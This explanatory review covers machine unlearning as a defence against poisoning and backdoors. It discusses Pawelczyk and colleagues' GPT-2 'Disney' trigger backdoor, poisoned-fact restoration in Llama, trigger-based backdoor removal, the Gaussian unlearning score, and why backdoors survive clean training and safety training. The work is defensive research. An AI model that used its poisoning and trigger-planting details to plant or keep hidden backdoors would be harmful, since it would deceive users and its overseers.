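Two methods share the column reporting 10% accuracy, which is what random guessing achieves with ten classes, but it is not certain which two they are. An early version of the study names NegGrad+ and GA in both the table's header and its caption. In the later version, the header and caption are inconsistent about whether NGD belongs in the column. NGD is unlikely to belong there, because it differs from GD only by a small amount of noise, and GD reached about 87%. NegGrad+, by contrast, tries to increase the loss on the poisoned images, which can have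 enormous gradients because nothing limited how much they were altered. Those gradients could overwhelm the small weight NegGrad+ gives these images, and would also explain why GA had already collapsed after two epochs.

### What the retraining column means

All the shares above depend on the figure of 89.24% for retraining, which is the last entry in a column that runs from two epochs to ten. A model retrained for the full 100 epochs would presumably have a single figure. The best clue to why the column has several is in the early version of the study, where Pawelczyk and colleagues describe the improvement from GD and SCRUB as "weaker than retraining with the same budget, rendering unlearning meaningless". Each row therefore seems to compare unlearning with a network trained on the clean data for the same number of epochs.

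On this reading, unlearning saved no computation. Two epochs of retraining gave 87.04%. GD needed eight epochs to pass that figure with 750 poisoned pictures and never reached it with 1,250. An owner would do better to retrain from scratch and stop early. The 10% allowance would also be less restrictive than it appears, since ten epochs would retrain a network to about 89%.

But if retraining began from random weights, reaching 87% in two epochs is unusually fast for a standard ResNet-18, especially compared with EUk, which had to relearn only three layers and had reached 50% after ten epochs. Retraining may have used much larger steps than unlearning did, or it may have started from a network that already had some training. If it started from such a network, the column would not show how long retraining from scratch takes, and the claim that unlearning is "meaningless" here would be unsupported.

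This uncertainty also means that the shares of accuracy recovered, which were calculated from a retraining accuracy of 89.24%, are more likely to be too high than too low. Retraining accuracy had nearly levelled off, rising only 0.10 points between the eighth and tenth epochs, but a full run of 100 epochs could still end higher. If it reached 92%, for example, GD's share would fall from 80% to 58% with 750 poisoned images and from 87% to 76% with 1,250.

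## What happens in language models when every poisoned text is supplied?

Pawelczyk and colleagues planted a backdoor in GPT-2, and none of the six methods they tried removed it. In later experiments on models more than 20 times as large, one method restored most of the facts that false texts had corrupted, and several suppressed backdoors once the defender knew or had estimated the trigger. But these methods used much more computation than the 10% limit allows.

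### The "Disney" backdoor in GPT-2

Pawelczyk and colleagues used 25,000 film reviews from IMDb, each labeled positive or negative. GPT-2 writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so they turned each review into a text that ends with "The sentiment of the review is" followed by the label. The model therefore has to write the label from a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens instead of choosing between two classes.

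The trigger is "Disney", an ordinary word that occurs in 355 of the training reviews (1.4%) and 58 of the test reviews. The attacker gives all 355 training reviews a false label, a technique that Wan and colleagues published in 2023. After the model is fine-tuned on the poisoned data for ten epochs, each unlearning method is applied for one epoch to try to remove the backdoor, with the 355 reviews as the forget set.

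Pawelczyk and colleagues describe the false labels in two incompatible ways. In one sentence they flip the label between positive and negative. In the next, the poisoned text ends with "Disney" instead of a label. The two versions call for different standards of success, because a clean model that gets 88% of reviews right would mistakenly give the flipped label to about seven of the 58 test reviews but would almost never answer "Disney".

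They print exact figures only for EUk and describe the other results in words:

- GD and CFk brought minimal or no improvement.
- NGD did not remove the backdoor, and NegGrad+ never came close.
- GA did not repeat the improvement it had produced against targeted poisoning in the image classifier.
- EUk left the model with 0% test accuracy and 100% poison success, whether it ran for three-fifths of an epoch, four-fifths or a full one.

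EUk's 0% accuracy is odd because random guessing between two labels would get about half the reviews right. The model is probably not writing the labels at all. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that replacing the last layers severely damaged GPT-2's ability to generate text. This is plausible, since one epoch of film reviews is very little training for new layers. But a model that can't write a label should not be able to write the attacker's false label every time.

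A likely explanation is that "poison success" counts every wrong answer on the 58 Disney reviews. Pawelczyk and colleagues use the misclassification rate as their general measure for this kind of attack. If they used it here, any model that writes nonsense would score 100%, and the figure would not show whether the backdoor survived. EUk failed either way, because it left the model useless. The same problem would inflate the score of any other method that damaged the model's output.

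This experiment did not include SCRUB or SSD. The claim that SCRUB "completely fails" against targeted poisoning is therefore based only on the image classifier, and SSD has no published results on GPT-2 for any of the attacks. EUk and NGD did better against Gaussian poisoning when GPT-2 had an ordinary classifier's output layer, so the failures here may be partly due to the model having to generate text.

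The experiment is also narrow. It covers one small model from 2019, one trigger word and one task. With only 58 test reviews, each one moves the score by 1.7 percentage points. To save computation, the researchers cut every review to 128 tokens, and they say a longer limit would have made the attack substantially more successful. One probable reason is that some reviews mention Disney only after the cut, so the model never sees the word. The six methods therefore failed even against a weaker backdoor than the attacker could have planted. The experiment doesn't show that they would also fail on a modern model, or against a trigger that isn't a common word.

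### Restoring corrupted facts

*RESTOR* (Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues, 2024) tested larger models with a different kind of harmful data. Before poisoning, Llama-3 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, correctly answered 65.84% of questions about 1,051 facts on 50 people, such as their birthplaces and occupations. GPT-4 then wrote 3,000 passages containing false versions of these facts. Each passage had five false statements about one person, and most also had true statements about unrelated subjects, such as countries and landmarks. The researchers trained Llama on the passages for five epochs.

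Every unlearning method used the false passages as its forget set and general web text as its retain set, and none trained on the correct facts. Since the false passages came last in training, the model from just before that stage was not trained on them and serves the same purpose as a retrained model.

They compared GA, NPO and a method they call KL, which pushes the model's predictions on the false passages away from the corrupted model's predictions, much like the third term in SCRUB. All three methods also train the model on the retain set. The table gives the percentage of questions that the model answered correctly after each method. The clean model answered 65.84% correctly.

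| True statements per passage | Corrupted model | GA | KL | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.46 | 49.32 | 62.10 | 63.12 |
| 5 | 50.71 | 42.17 | 45.16 | 64.92 |
| 10 | 49.35 | 32.73 | 41.80 | 62.80 |
| 15 | 50.36 | 34.85 | 47.52 | 63.95 |
| 20 | 45.72 | 35.29 | 41.95 | 63.41 |
| 25 | 44.45 | 38.03 | 44.65 | 63.91 |

Passages without any true statements did little damage. In the other five cases, NPO recovered between 82% and 94% of the lost accuracy. GA made the model worse in all six cases, and KL made it worse in four.

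Rezaei and colleagues looked at the questions that the clean model got right and the corrupted model got wrong, with 20 true statements per passage. NPO restored the right answer to 73% of them, KL to 39% and GA to 21%. GA removed most of the false answers, but in 66% of cases it replaced them with a different wrong answer. It also lost 32% of the correct answers that had survived the corruption, compared with under 4% for NPO. GA would have scored almost as high as NPO on a test that only checked whether the false answers were gone.

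NPO could restore facts it never trained on only because the corrupted model still held them in some form. In another test, false passages about 25 of the people lowered accuracy on the other 25 from 64.97% to 50.32%, nearly as much as they lowered it on the people they described. The passages seem to have changed how the model answers whole types of question more than they overwrote single facts, and NPO may work by reversing that general change. NPO did best on properties the clean model knew well, such as citizenship, and mostly failed on ones it had known poorly, such as cause of death.

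NPO worked less well in some cases. On Mistral 7B, the false passages lowered accuracy from 51.95% to 35.03%, and NPO raised it only to 42.47%, recovering 44% of the loss. When Rezaei and colleagues trained Llama on one set of false passages for ten epochs, NPO recovered about 55% of the loss.

In the hardest test, Rezaei and colleagues replaced common names in 3,107 passages from Wikipedia articles with the names of five people, so that Jacques Cousteau, for example, was credited with parts of Beyoncé's career. Accuracy on questions about those five people fell from 67.28% to 30.86%. After unlearning, it was 32.41% with GA, 28.39% with KL and 31.17% with NPO, so none of them recovered much of the lost accuracy. They don't know why. One possibility is that these passages rarely give a direct wrong answer to the test questions, so making the passages less likely does little to change the model's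 answers.

GA and KL partly succeeded in some settings. In an additional experiment, GPT-4 wrote the true text first and then inserted the false statements. Against those passages, GA recovered 35% to 52% of the lost accuracy and KL recovered 55% to 67%, while NPO again did best. GA and KL also improved when the forget set contained only the false statements, in short passages. With Llama corrupted by the passages that contain 20 true statements, this change raised KL's result from 41.95% to 57.67% and GA's from 35.29% to 47.51%. An owner who has every poisoned text may therefore get better results by extracting and unlearning only the false statements instead of the whole texts, at least with these two methods.

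Several features of the design make recovery easier than it would be after a real attack. Rezaei and colleagues used LoRA for both corruption and unlearning. LoRA trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original weights, which held the original facts, unchanged. The false passages also came last in training, and the order of training can affect how well GA and NPO work. The settings for each method came from a trial on 100 of the facts, so the owner still needs some correct answers to choose the settings.

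The methods also had more computation than Pawelczyk and colleagues allowed. NPO made three passes over the false passages and trained on the retain set as well. The original corruption took five passes, so a 10% limit would have allowed half a pass. The false passages have no trigger and were not designed to resist removal. Rezaei and colleagues leave adversarial poisoning to future work.

### Removing a backdoor with a known trigger

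A complete list of poisoned texts often reveals the trigger. Someone who read the 355 film reviews would soon notice that all of them mention Disney. The model's owner could then train it on new texts in which the trigger is followed by a normal continuation. None of the eight methods that Pawelczyk and colleagues tested does this.

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, tested backdoor unlearning on six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They planted up to eight backdoors in each model, and the trigger for each backdoor was three unusual words. One trigger makes the model continue in French, and another makes it write "MY NAME IS BOB". One family of models, Gaperon, already had language-switching backdoors from its original training. To remove a backdoor, they trained the model on ordinary web text with the trigger inserted into 1% of the samples,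 and left the text after the trigger unchanged. The defender here knows one trigger but does not use the original poisoned texts.

Twenty training steps were enough to suppress the chosen backdoor. The same training on web text without the trigger left all the backdoors in place in Llama 3.1 8B, which is consistent with the poor results of GD in GPT-2. The difference was that 1% of the samples in the first run had normal text after the trigger.

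Removing one backdoor sometimes removed others too. In Llama 3.1 8B, training the model to ignore the German trigger, or either of the triggers that control capital letters, also suppressed the French trigger. Training against the "BOB" trigger barely affected the French one, and the two backdoors that produce a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of the others.

Bouger and colleagues measured success as the share of 1,000 test texts on which the trigger still worked, and they checked general ability with standard benchmarks. Neither measure shows whether the model now behaves like one that never had the backdoor. Planting the backdoors took 50 steps of the same size, so removal used 40% as much training as insertion. That is reasonable if the alternative is to repeat all of a model's original training, but it is four times the limit that Pawelczyk and colleagues set as a share of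 fine-tuning.

The share of texts on which a trigger produces the attacker's chosen label can also fall while the trigger still controls the model's answer. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Shift the Trigger*, found that GA on a text classifier moves the trigger's effect to other classes. A trigger that used to make the model label every news story "sports" might now make it label every story "business". One can detect this by adding the trigger to test texts from every class and comparing the model's accuracy with that of a retrained model.

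Zhao and colleagues also propose Robust Gradient Ascent (RGA), which adds a penalty to keep GA from going too far, and they report that it removes backdoors while preserving the model's usefulness. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) reports similar results for GA in CLIP, a model that links images with text, where GA on the true triggered examples can remove a backdoor but often overshoots and greatly reduces accuracy.

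*Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2026) reports the broadest comparison with retraining. It covers 45 settings, combining five language models, from 66 million to about 7 billion parameters, with three text-classification tasks and three kinds of trigger: rare words, a fixed phrase and an unusual sentence structure. The paper's method, TICU, adds the trigger to a copy of a clean text and trains the model to respond to both versions in the same way. It also penalises large changes to the weights.

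In 31 of the 45 settings, TICU brought accuracy on triggered texts to within two percentage points of the retrained model's. The best other method in each setting, always NPO or RGA, did so in 24. With the sentence-structure trigger in Llama-2 7B, accuracy on triggered film-review snippets was 53.21% before unlearning, 66.89% after NPO and 79.35% after TICU, compared with 78.99% for the retrained model. These results are much better than any that Pawelczyk and colleagues report for GPT-2.

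Mistral 7B was harder to repair. TICU ended more than three points away from the retrained model in eight of Mistral's nine settings. In the worst setting, news stories with the sentence-structure trigger, TICU reached 46.80% against 78.50% for retraining, and the best rival did slightly worse. Some of the published figures also need checking. For the small model DistilBERT, one entry lists 95.29% accuracy on triggered texts and a trigger that still flips 60.30% of the texts it could flip, but both figures cannot be right in a task with two classes of equal size.

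Chapagain and colleagues estimated the trigger from suspected poisoned texts picked out by a detection program, so their experiment does not test full identification. They did not measure how many poisoned texts the program missed, so it is unclear whether TICU or the detector caused the failures. The successes are easier to interpret, since a complete list of poisoned texts should only help.

The more serious objection is that TICU doesn't save computation compared with repeating the fine-tuning. Training the poisoned models took five epochs, while TICU took ten and processed two versions of each text. Fine-tuning again on the clean texts would presumably have needed less computation and removed the poison entirely. TICU could still be useful to someone who has a backdoored model but not the clean starting model, or when the poison entered during a much longer training run.

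### Backdoors that nobody has identified

Some defences need neither the trigger nor the poisoned texts. In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) plant new backdoors in the model and then remove them, to try to remove the unknown ones at the same time. In *BackFlush*, Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026) use a similar procedure with harmless additional data. They report that the attacker's trigger then works about 1% of the time and that accuracy on clean inputs is about 99%. They measure success by the attack rate and ordinary performance, so it is again unclear whether the model matches a retrained one.

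GA also removed the backdoors in Rachapudi and colleagues' tests, but it destroyed the model's watermark, a secret input and response that the owner had trained into the model to prove ownership. A watermark works the same way as a backdoor, so GA could not remove one without the other. Rachapudi and colleagues replaced GA with a gentler method that rotates the model's internal representations of words.

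If these results hold up, some backdoors can be removed without a list of poisoned texts, and the failures in GPT-2 would be due more to the particular methods and the small computing budget than to any general difficulty of removing backdoors from language models. The results of Bouger and colleagues partly support this, since removing one backdoor also suppressed some others, but a defender can't count on this effect because fixed-sentence backdoors survived.

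A 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues, cited by Bouger and colleagues, found that backdoors can survive safety training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests and behave well. The developers in that study did not know the trigger, so the safety training never showed the model how to behave when the trigger appeared. The result is evidence about undiscovered backdoors, and it does not show what a developer could do with the trigger or a full list of the poisoned texts.

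## Can a trace of the poison remain when the model behaves normally?

Backdoors and false facts show up in a model's answers. Pawelczyk and colleagues designed Gaussian poisoning, which adds random noise to training pictures, to detect influence that doesn't show up there. After unlearning by gradient descent, their image classifier was as accurate as a retrained model, but the trace of the noisy pictures was as strong as before unlearning. The trace is faint, however, and no one has measured any harm from it.

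### How the test works

The auditor has to plant the noise before training, so they can use the test to evaluate an unlearning method but not to check a model that someone else has already trained.

1. Choose some training inputs at random. In the main image experiment these were 750 pictures.
2. Add random noise ξ to each chosen picture x, keep its correct label, and store the noise. Every component of ξ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s.
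3. Train the model on the full dataset, including the noisy pictures.
4. Run the unlearning method with the noisy pictures as the forget set.
5. For each of them, go back to the clean picture x and compute the input gradient g. The gradients in earlier sections concerned changes to the weights. This one keeps the weights fixed and gives the change to the pixels that would raise the loss fastest.
6. Compute the score

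I = ⟨g, ξ⟩ / (s‖g‖).

The Gaussian Unlearning Score is the average of I over the forget set. Numerical noise can't be added directly to words, so for GPT-2 Pawelczyk and colleagues added it to the token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model.

They describe the noise on the pictures as visually undetectable, which is doubtful. It had a variance of 0.32, or a standard deviation of 0.57. Even if they had first rescaled the pixel values to a standard deviation of one, as is common, the noise would be more than half as large as the variation in the pictures. This hardly matters for an audit, since the auditor doesn't need to hide the noise.

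### Why a clean model averages zero

A retrained model has never been exposed to the noise, so its input gradient g does not depend on ξ. The inner product is the sum

⟨g, ξ⟩ = g₁ξ₁ + g₂ξ₂ + … + g_dξ_d,

where d is the number of input values, 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 picture. Each term is normal with mean 0 and variance s²g_i². The terms are independent, so their variances add up to s²‖g‖². Dividing by s‖g‖ leaves a normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1, whatever the network or the picture. The auditor therefore knows how a retrained model would score without having to train one. As a check, Pawelczyk and colleagues scored a poisoned model against fresh noise that it had not trained on, and got a mean of 0.013 and a standard deviation of 1.014.

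Training on the noisy pictures breaks the independence. Suppose the network's first layer multiplies the input by a matrix of weights W. Let δ be the gradient of the loss with respect to that layer's output. A training step on the noisy picture subtracts ηδ(x + ξ)ᵀ from W, so a copy of the noise enters the weights. The input gradient at the clean picture is later Wᵀδ′, where δ′ is the new value of δ. Its inner product with ξ now contains the term

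−η(δ·δ′)‖ξ‖².

The squared length of the noise is always positive and here averages 3,072 × 0.32, or about 983. If δ and δ′ tend to point the same way, the scores shift below zero. Training lowered the loss at the noisy picture, so moving from the clean picture towards the noisy one should lower the loss, and the gradient, which points towards higher loss, should point away from the noise.

Pawelczyk and colleagues predict a mean greater than zero, but their histograms give it as −0.346 before unlearning and −0.234 after. The calculation above also favours a negative mean. Their prediction seems to come from an extreme example in which the input gradient equals the noise. They say they flag a picture as poisoned if its score exceeds a threshold, but with a negative mean that rule would catch fewer poisoned pictures than chance. Their published detection rates make sense only if they reversed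 the sign, and their detection curves do use 0.346 and 0.234 without the minus sign.

The extreme example still shows how small the observed shift is. A model whose input gradient was exactly the noise would score about √3,072, or 55, and the observed shift of 0.346 is less than 1% of that. (Pawelczyk and colleagues give √(d/2), about 39, for this example because they divide by a different quantity there.)

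### A worked case

The histograms come from a ResNet-18 trained on data that included 750 noisy pictures. Pawelczyk and colleagues tried to make the model unlearn these pictures by noisy gradient descent (NGD) with a noise variance of 10⁻⁷. The scores kept a standard deviation of almost exactly 1 throughout, so they differ from a clean model's scores only in their mean.

To turn the mean into a detection rate, the auditor fixes how often they will tolerate a false alarm. If μ is the size of the mean and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, then

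detection rate = 1 − Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − false positive rate) − μ).

For a false positive rate of 1%, the threshold is Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.326. Before unlearning, the probability that a poisoned picture passes it is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 2.326 − 0.346 = 1.980, which is 2.4%. After unlearning, the cutoff rises to 2.326 − 0.234 = 2.092 and the probability falls to 1.8%, whereas perfect removal would give 1%.

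Among the 750 pictures, the auditor would thus flag about 18 before unlearning, 14 after it, and 7 or 8 if the model were clean. These counts are very weak evidence about any one picture. The average over all 750 is much stronger evidence, because its standard error for a clean model is only 1/√750, or 0.037. A mean of 0.234 is more than six standard errors from zero. The test can show almost beyond doubt that the model still depends on the forget set, but it provides little evidence about which pictures were in it.

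### Results on the image classifier

Pawelczyk and colleagues repeated the test with three sizes of forget set. The table gives the percentage of noisy pictures detected at a 1% false positive rate, and test accuracy for the smallest and largest forget sets.

| | Detected, 750 | Detected, 1,000 | Detected, 1,250 | Accuracy, 750 | Accuracy, 1,250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 2.8 | 2.6 | 3.1 | – | – |
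| GD | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 90.2 | 89.4 |
| CFk | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 90.2 | 89.4 |
| EUk | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 88.8 | 87.9 |
| NegGrad+ | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 85.0 | 86.1 |
| GA | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 62.1 | 71.9 |
| NGD | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 87.3 | 86.5 |
| Retrained model | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 89.9 | 90.6 |

GD and CFk had no measurable effect. Differences of 0.2 points are well within chance, because a detection rate near 2.8% on 750 pictures has a standard error of about 0.2 points even when averaged over eight runs. The accuracies reported for GD and CFk are identical for all three forget sets, which may be a copying error. SCRUB and SSD appear only in a bar chart without printed values, and neither reached the level of a retrained model. SSD failed at every setting that Pawelczyk and colleagues tried, including settings strong enough to reduce accuracy.

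NGD came closest to removing the trace. With 750 pictures it removed 1.3 of the 1.8 points by which detection exceeded chance, about 72%, and lowered accuracy by 2.6 points. This is a larger improvement than in the worked case, perhaps because the table includes runs with the higher of the two noise levels tested. Detection also fell with more training, from 2.0% after six epochs to 1.7% after eight and 1.5% after ten. A longer run might have removed nearly all of the trace, but accuracy was also falling, from 88.6% after six epochs to 87.8% after ten. Detection for EUk stayed at about 2.6% over the same epochs.

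As with targeted poisoning, GA's improvement may come from general damage to the model, since accuracy had dropped to 62.1%. Such damage changes the input gradient and can make it align less with the noise, simply because other errors now dominate the gradient.

### Results on GPT-2

In these experiments, GPT-2 had an ordinary classifier's output layer. Pawelczyk and colleagues added noise with a variance of 0.1 to 375 or 625 of the film reviews (1.5% or 2.5%). They report exact figures for four methods, this time at a false positive rate of 10%, so random guessing would have a true positive rate of 10%.

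| | Detected, 375 | Detected, 625 | Accuracy, 375 | Accuracy, 625 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 11.87 | 14.32 | – | – |
| GD | 11.93 | 14.36 | 88.5 | 88.8 |
| NegGrad+ | 11.73 | 14.56 | 88.4 | 88.9 |
| SCRUB | 11.67 | 13.00 | 88.2 | 81.8 |
| NGD | 12.13 | 11.00 | 88.3 | 81.4 |
| Retrained model | 10.00 | 10.00 | 87.9 | 88.5 |

With 375 reviews, there was little trace of the poison to remove. A detection rate of 11.87% corresponds to a mean of about 0.10, less than a third of the shift in the worked image example. At the 1% false positive rate used for the images, the same mean would give a detection rate of about 1.3%. Chance moves a rate measured on 375 reviews by about 1.5 percentage points from run to run, and the average of five runs by about 0.7 points, so the differences between the four methods are not meaningful.

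With 625 reviews the signal is clearer. NGD removed most of it and SCRUB removed about 30%, but accuracy fell by around seven points with each. With NGD, detection was still 12.5% and accuracy 88.2% after four-fifths of an epoch, and both fell during the last fifth.

The study describes these results more favourably than the numbers warrant. It says that SCRUB "fares well" against Gaussian poisons in GPT-2 and that NGD succeeds in alleviating them, but it also says that NGD's good performance on images does not extend to the language task. The numbers fit this last statement better.

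It is unclear why the signal is so weak in GPT-2. Pawelczyk and colleagues argue that the test gains power as inputs get larger, and they confirmed this for pictures between 26 by 26 and 32 by 32 pixels. But this version of GPT-2 represents each token by 1,024 numbers, so even a short review is a much larger input than a CIFAR-10 picture. The smaller noise and shorter training may matter more than input size.

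### What a standard membership attack misses

Most evaluations of unlearning rely on a membership inference attack, which predicts from a model's behaviour whether an example was in its training set. The standard version classifies an example as a member if the model's loss on it is below a threshold, because models usually have lower losses on examples they were trained on. After successful unlearning, the attack should flag forgotten examples no more often than examples the model was never trained on.

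In Pawelczyk and colleagues' image experiment, the Gaussian test showed that none of the methods had fully removed the forget set, although most appeared to pass the loss attack at a 1% false positive rate. Passing the loss attack was not evidence of removal, because the attack detected members at about the rate of chance even in the original model, which had been trained on the forget set and had not yet undergone any unlearning.

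This is probably because a good classifier also has a loss near zero on many pictures it has never seen. A threshold strict enough to exclude 99% of the unseen pictures excludes nearly all the training pictures too. The Gaussian test avoids this problem because, for each picture, the auditor knows which random pattern to look for.

This is a comparison with a weak attack. Stronger attacks estimate each example's loss with and without that example in the training set, which can require training hundreds of additional models. Pawelczyk and colleagues did not run one. They argue for the Gaussian test mainly because it needs only a single training run and takes about half a minute for ResNet-18 and a minute for GPT-2.

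Simple membership attacks can also reveal more when the auditor has a retrained model for comparison. In *The Unseen Threat*, Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) tested the same eight methods on clean CIFAR-10 data, with half the pictures in one class to be forgotten. They trained a small classifier to tell training pictures from test pictures by the model's output probabilities. On a model retrained without the forgotten pictures, the classifier wrongly labelled 77.5% of them as training data. After GD it labelled 99.9% of them as training data, nearly the same as the 99.93% before unlearning. The 77.5% error rate makes the attack useless for deciding whether a particular picture was in the training set, but the gap between the retrained model and GD still shows that GD failed.

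*Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (2025) argues that an unlearned model should have about the same membership score as a model that never saw the forget set, so the lowest possible score is the wrong target. Methods that minimise the score often push it outside the range of models that never saw the set, which makes the unlearned model recognisable. Similarly, the Gaussian score should have a mean of zero, and a large shift in either direction would be evidence of a remaining trace.

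### How others have used the score

Sepahvand, Thudi and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Per-Instance Privacy for Machine Unlearning*, used the Gaussian score, accuracy on the forget set and a membership attack to measure how long fine-tuning on the retain set takes to forget clean CIFAR-10 pictures. They ranked the pictures by an estimate of how much each had influenced training, based on the size of its gradients, and built five forget sets of 1,000 pictures from different parts of the ranking. Forget sets with more influential pictures took longer to unlearn on all three measures. This agreement is some evidence that the Gaussian score tracks a real property of the data rather than just a peculiarity of the added noise.

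They had to retune the test because smaller noise variances suited their set-up better than the 0.32 used by Pawelczyk and colleagues, and they settled on 0.062. Both studies trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, so the best noise level evidently depends on details of training. Scores from different studies therefore can't be compared directly, and a method that passes at one noise level might fail at another.

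Their results also suggest that GD's complete failure in Pawelczyk and colleagues' test is not inevitable. They report unlearning times for the Gaussian score, defined as the number of epochs until a measure comes within 5% of its value for a retrained model, so plain fine-tuning apparently reached that threshold. They tuned the step size and allowed 25 epochs after 150 epochs of training, which is about 17% of the original computation, compared with 10% in Pawelczyk and colleagues' test. It is unclear what "within 5%" means for a score whose expected value in a retrained model is zero.

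### Does the trace matter?

The score measures influence, which need not be harmful. It also doesn't predict which methods work against harmful poisons. NGD did best on the Gaussian test but still left targeted poison in the image classifier. GD left the Gaussian trace untouched but recovered at least 80% of the accuracy lost to indiscriminate poisoning. The score is therefore a poor guide for an owner who only wants to repair a damaged classifier.

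Any remaining influence is a problem in principle for someone who has promised to delete data, so the Gaussian test does count against the methods here. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) provide further evidence in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, where membership attacks showed large departures from retraining for uncertified methods but not for certified ones. It is less clear how much privacy is at stake. An attacker would learn very little about any one person from a detection rate of 1.5% against 1% by chance, although Pawelczyk and colleagues say their test precisely measures how much information the model retains about individual examples. The attacker would also need to know the exact noise in advance.

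Hsu and colleagues found a trace of clean data that does show up in behaviour. They made very small changes to forgotten CIFAR-10 pictures and compared how unlearned and retrained models answered. For more than 7% of the pictures, the unlearned model was more likely than the retrained one to recognise the altered versions. Some disagreement is unavoidable, because even two models retrained on the same data will differ on altered pictures, so only the excess over that background level matters.

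A hidden trace is more worrying if it can turn back into bad behaviour. In *Forgetting by Rewriting*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in a ResNet-18 and edited one layer to suppress it, using 10% of the poisoned images. The trigger then worked only 1.5% to 7.8% of the time. But earlier layers still stored the backdoor, and one to ten training steps on a batch that included a few poisoned images restored it. When the edited layer was the last one, a single step on 120 clean and eight poisoned images was enough, while a clean model given the same step hardly responded to the trigger. The experiment shows that a backdoor can have little effect on a model's answers and still be easy to revive. It does not show how often this happens when every poisoned example is known, because the developer in the experiment had not found most of the poison.

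The Gaussian test would not reliably catch such a case. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that no score computed from a model's outputs can show that data is gone. For any model, one can build another that gives the same outputs on every input but also stores all the original features in a hidden layer, connected to the output by weights of zero. The input gradient depends only on how the outputs change as the input changes, so both models would get the same Gaussian score. A mean of zero therefore does not rule out a remaining trace, though a mean far from zero is good evidence that some influence remains.

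## Why does further training on clean data leave the poison in place?

Pawelczyk and colleagues propose two hypotheses. The first is that poisoned examples move the weights further than the same number of clean examples would, so moving the weights back takes more steps than a 10% budget allows. The second is that the poison moves the weights in directions that the gradients of clean examples do not reach, so further training on clean data cannot move them back.

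An owner can overcome distance with more computation, but if direction is the obstacle, even unlimited clean training would fail. GD's result on Gaussian poison suggests that direction is the obstacle, because ten epochs left the trace as strong as before, and a slow correction should have weakened it a little.

### How far the poison moves the weights

Training a deep network twice on the same data produces different weights, so we can learn little about the poison from the distance between a poisoned network's weights and a retrained one's. Pawelczyk and colleagues therefore measured distances in a simpler model. They removed the last layer of a ResNet-18 trained on clean CIFAR-10 pictures and used the 4,096 numbers it computes for each picture as the input to a logistic regression. This model computes a weighted sum of these numbers for each class and converts the sums into probabilities.

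They trained the regression once on 50,000 pictures, 384 of them poisoned, and once on only the 49,616 clean ones. Then they added up the absolute differences between the two sets of weights. They did this for indiscriminate poison and for targeted poison, and repeated it with 384 random clean pictures in place of the poison for comparison. Both kinds of poison moved the weights much further than the clean pictures did.

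This is plausible, since removing 384 random pictures barely changes the weights when thousands of similar ones remain, whereas an attacker designs poison to change them. But a longer distance does not always take more steps, because gradient descent takes larger steps where the loss is steeper.

The measured distances may also depend on when training stopped. Pawelczyk and colleagues chose logistic regression because its loss is convex, which they say gives a unique best set of weights, but convexity alone does not guarantee one. If the 4,096 numbers separate the classes perfectly, which is likely for a network trained on these same pictures, training can keep lowering the regression's loss by making its weights ever larger, unless large weights are penalized.

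In the full network, the weights do not seem to have to move far for the damage to occur. The indiscriminate attack aims for bad weights at a Euclidean distance of only 1 from the clean network's. Spread evenly over the roughly 11 million weights of a ResNet-18, that is about 0.0003 per weight. Distance also doesn't explain why GD, with the same budget, repaired most of the indiscriminate damage but hardly any of the targeted damage. Both kinds of poison had moved the regression's weights a long way.

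### Directions that clean gradients do not reach

Linear regression shows exactly how the direction of a shift can put it beyond the reach of clean training. The model predicts w·x, the sum of the input's components multiplied by the weights. With the loss ½(w·x − y)² for an example with input x and label y, the average gradient on a retain set of n examples is

∇L_R(w) = (1/n) Σ (w·x_i − y_i) x_i.

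The bracket is a single number, the model's error on example i, so each step of gradient descent changes the weights by a linear combination of the retained inputs. The same is true of any series of steps, regardless of the batches or momentum used. The weights can be written as w = u + v, where u is a linear combination of retained inputs and v is perpendicular to all of them, so clean training can change u but not v.

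A model retrained from zero weights has v = 0. In the poisoned model, v contains whatever the poisoned inputs put there, and further training on clean data leaves it there. It does not affect predictions on the retained data, because v·x_i = 0 for every retained input. It affects predictions only on inputs that contain something the clean data lacks, such as a trigger. This limit of clean training mirrors the one Yu and colleagues found for gradient ascent.

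The smallest example has two weights. Let the clean input be (1, 0) and the poisoned input (0, 1), both with the label 1. Starting from zero, training on both inputs gives the weights (1, 1), and retraining on the clean input alone gives (1, 0). To unlearn the poison, the owner must lower the second weight from 1 to 0.

Suppose the owner continues training on the clean input. The model predicts 1 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 1, which is correct, so the gradient is (0, 0) and the weights stay at (1, 1) however long training continues. Both models predict 1 on the clean input, so a test on clean data cannot distinguish them. But if the second component is a trigger, adding it to the clean input gives (1, 1), for which the retrained model still predicts 1 and the "unlearned" model predicts 2.

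*Understanding Fine-tuning in Approximate Unlearning* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) proves this for forgotten data in general, in linear models with more weights than examples. If the forgotten and retained inputs have no features in common, fine-tuning on the retained data returns exactly the original model. If they share some features, the fine-tuned model still fits the forgotten data perfectly.

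The second result holds even though clean gradients now reach some of the weights that the poison changed. If the clean input in the example is changed to (1, 1), still with the label 1, training on both inputs gives the weights (0, 1), and retraining on the clean one alone gives (½, ½). Further clean training could move both weights, but the model at (0, 1) already predicts the clean label correctly, so neither weight changes.

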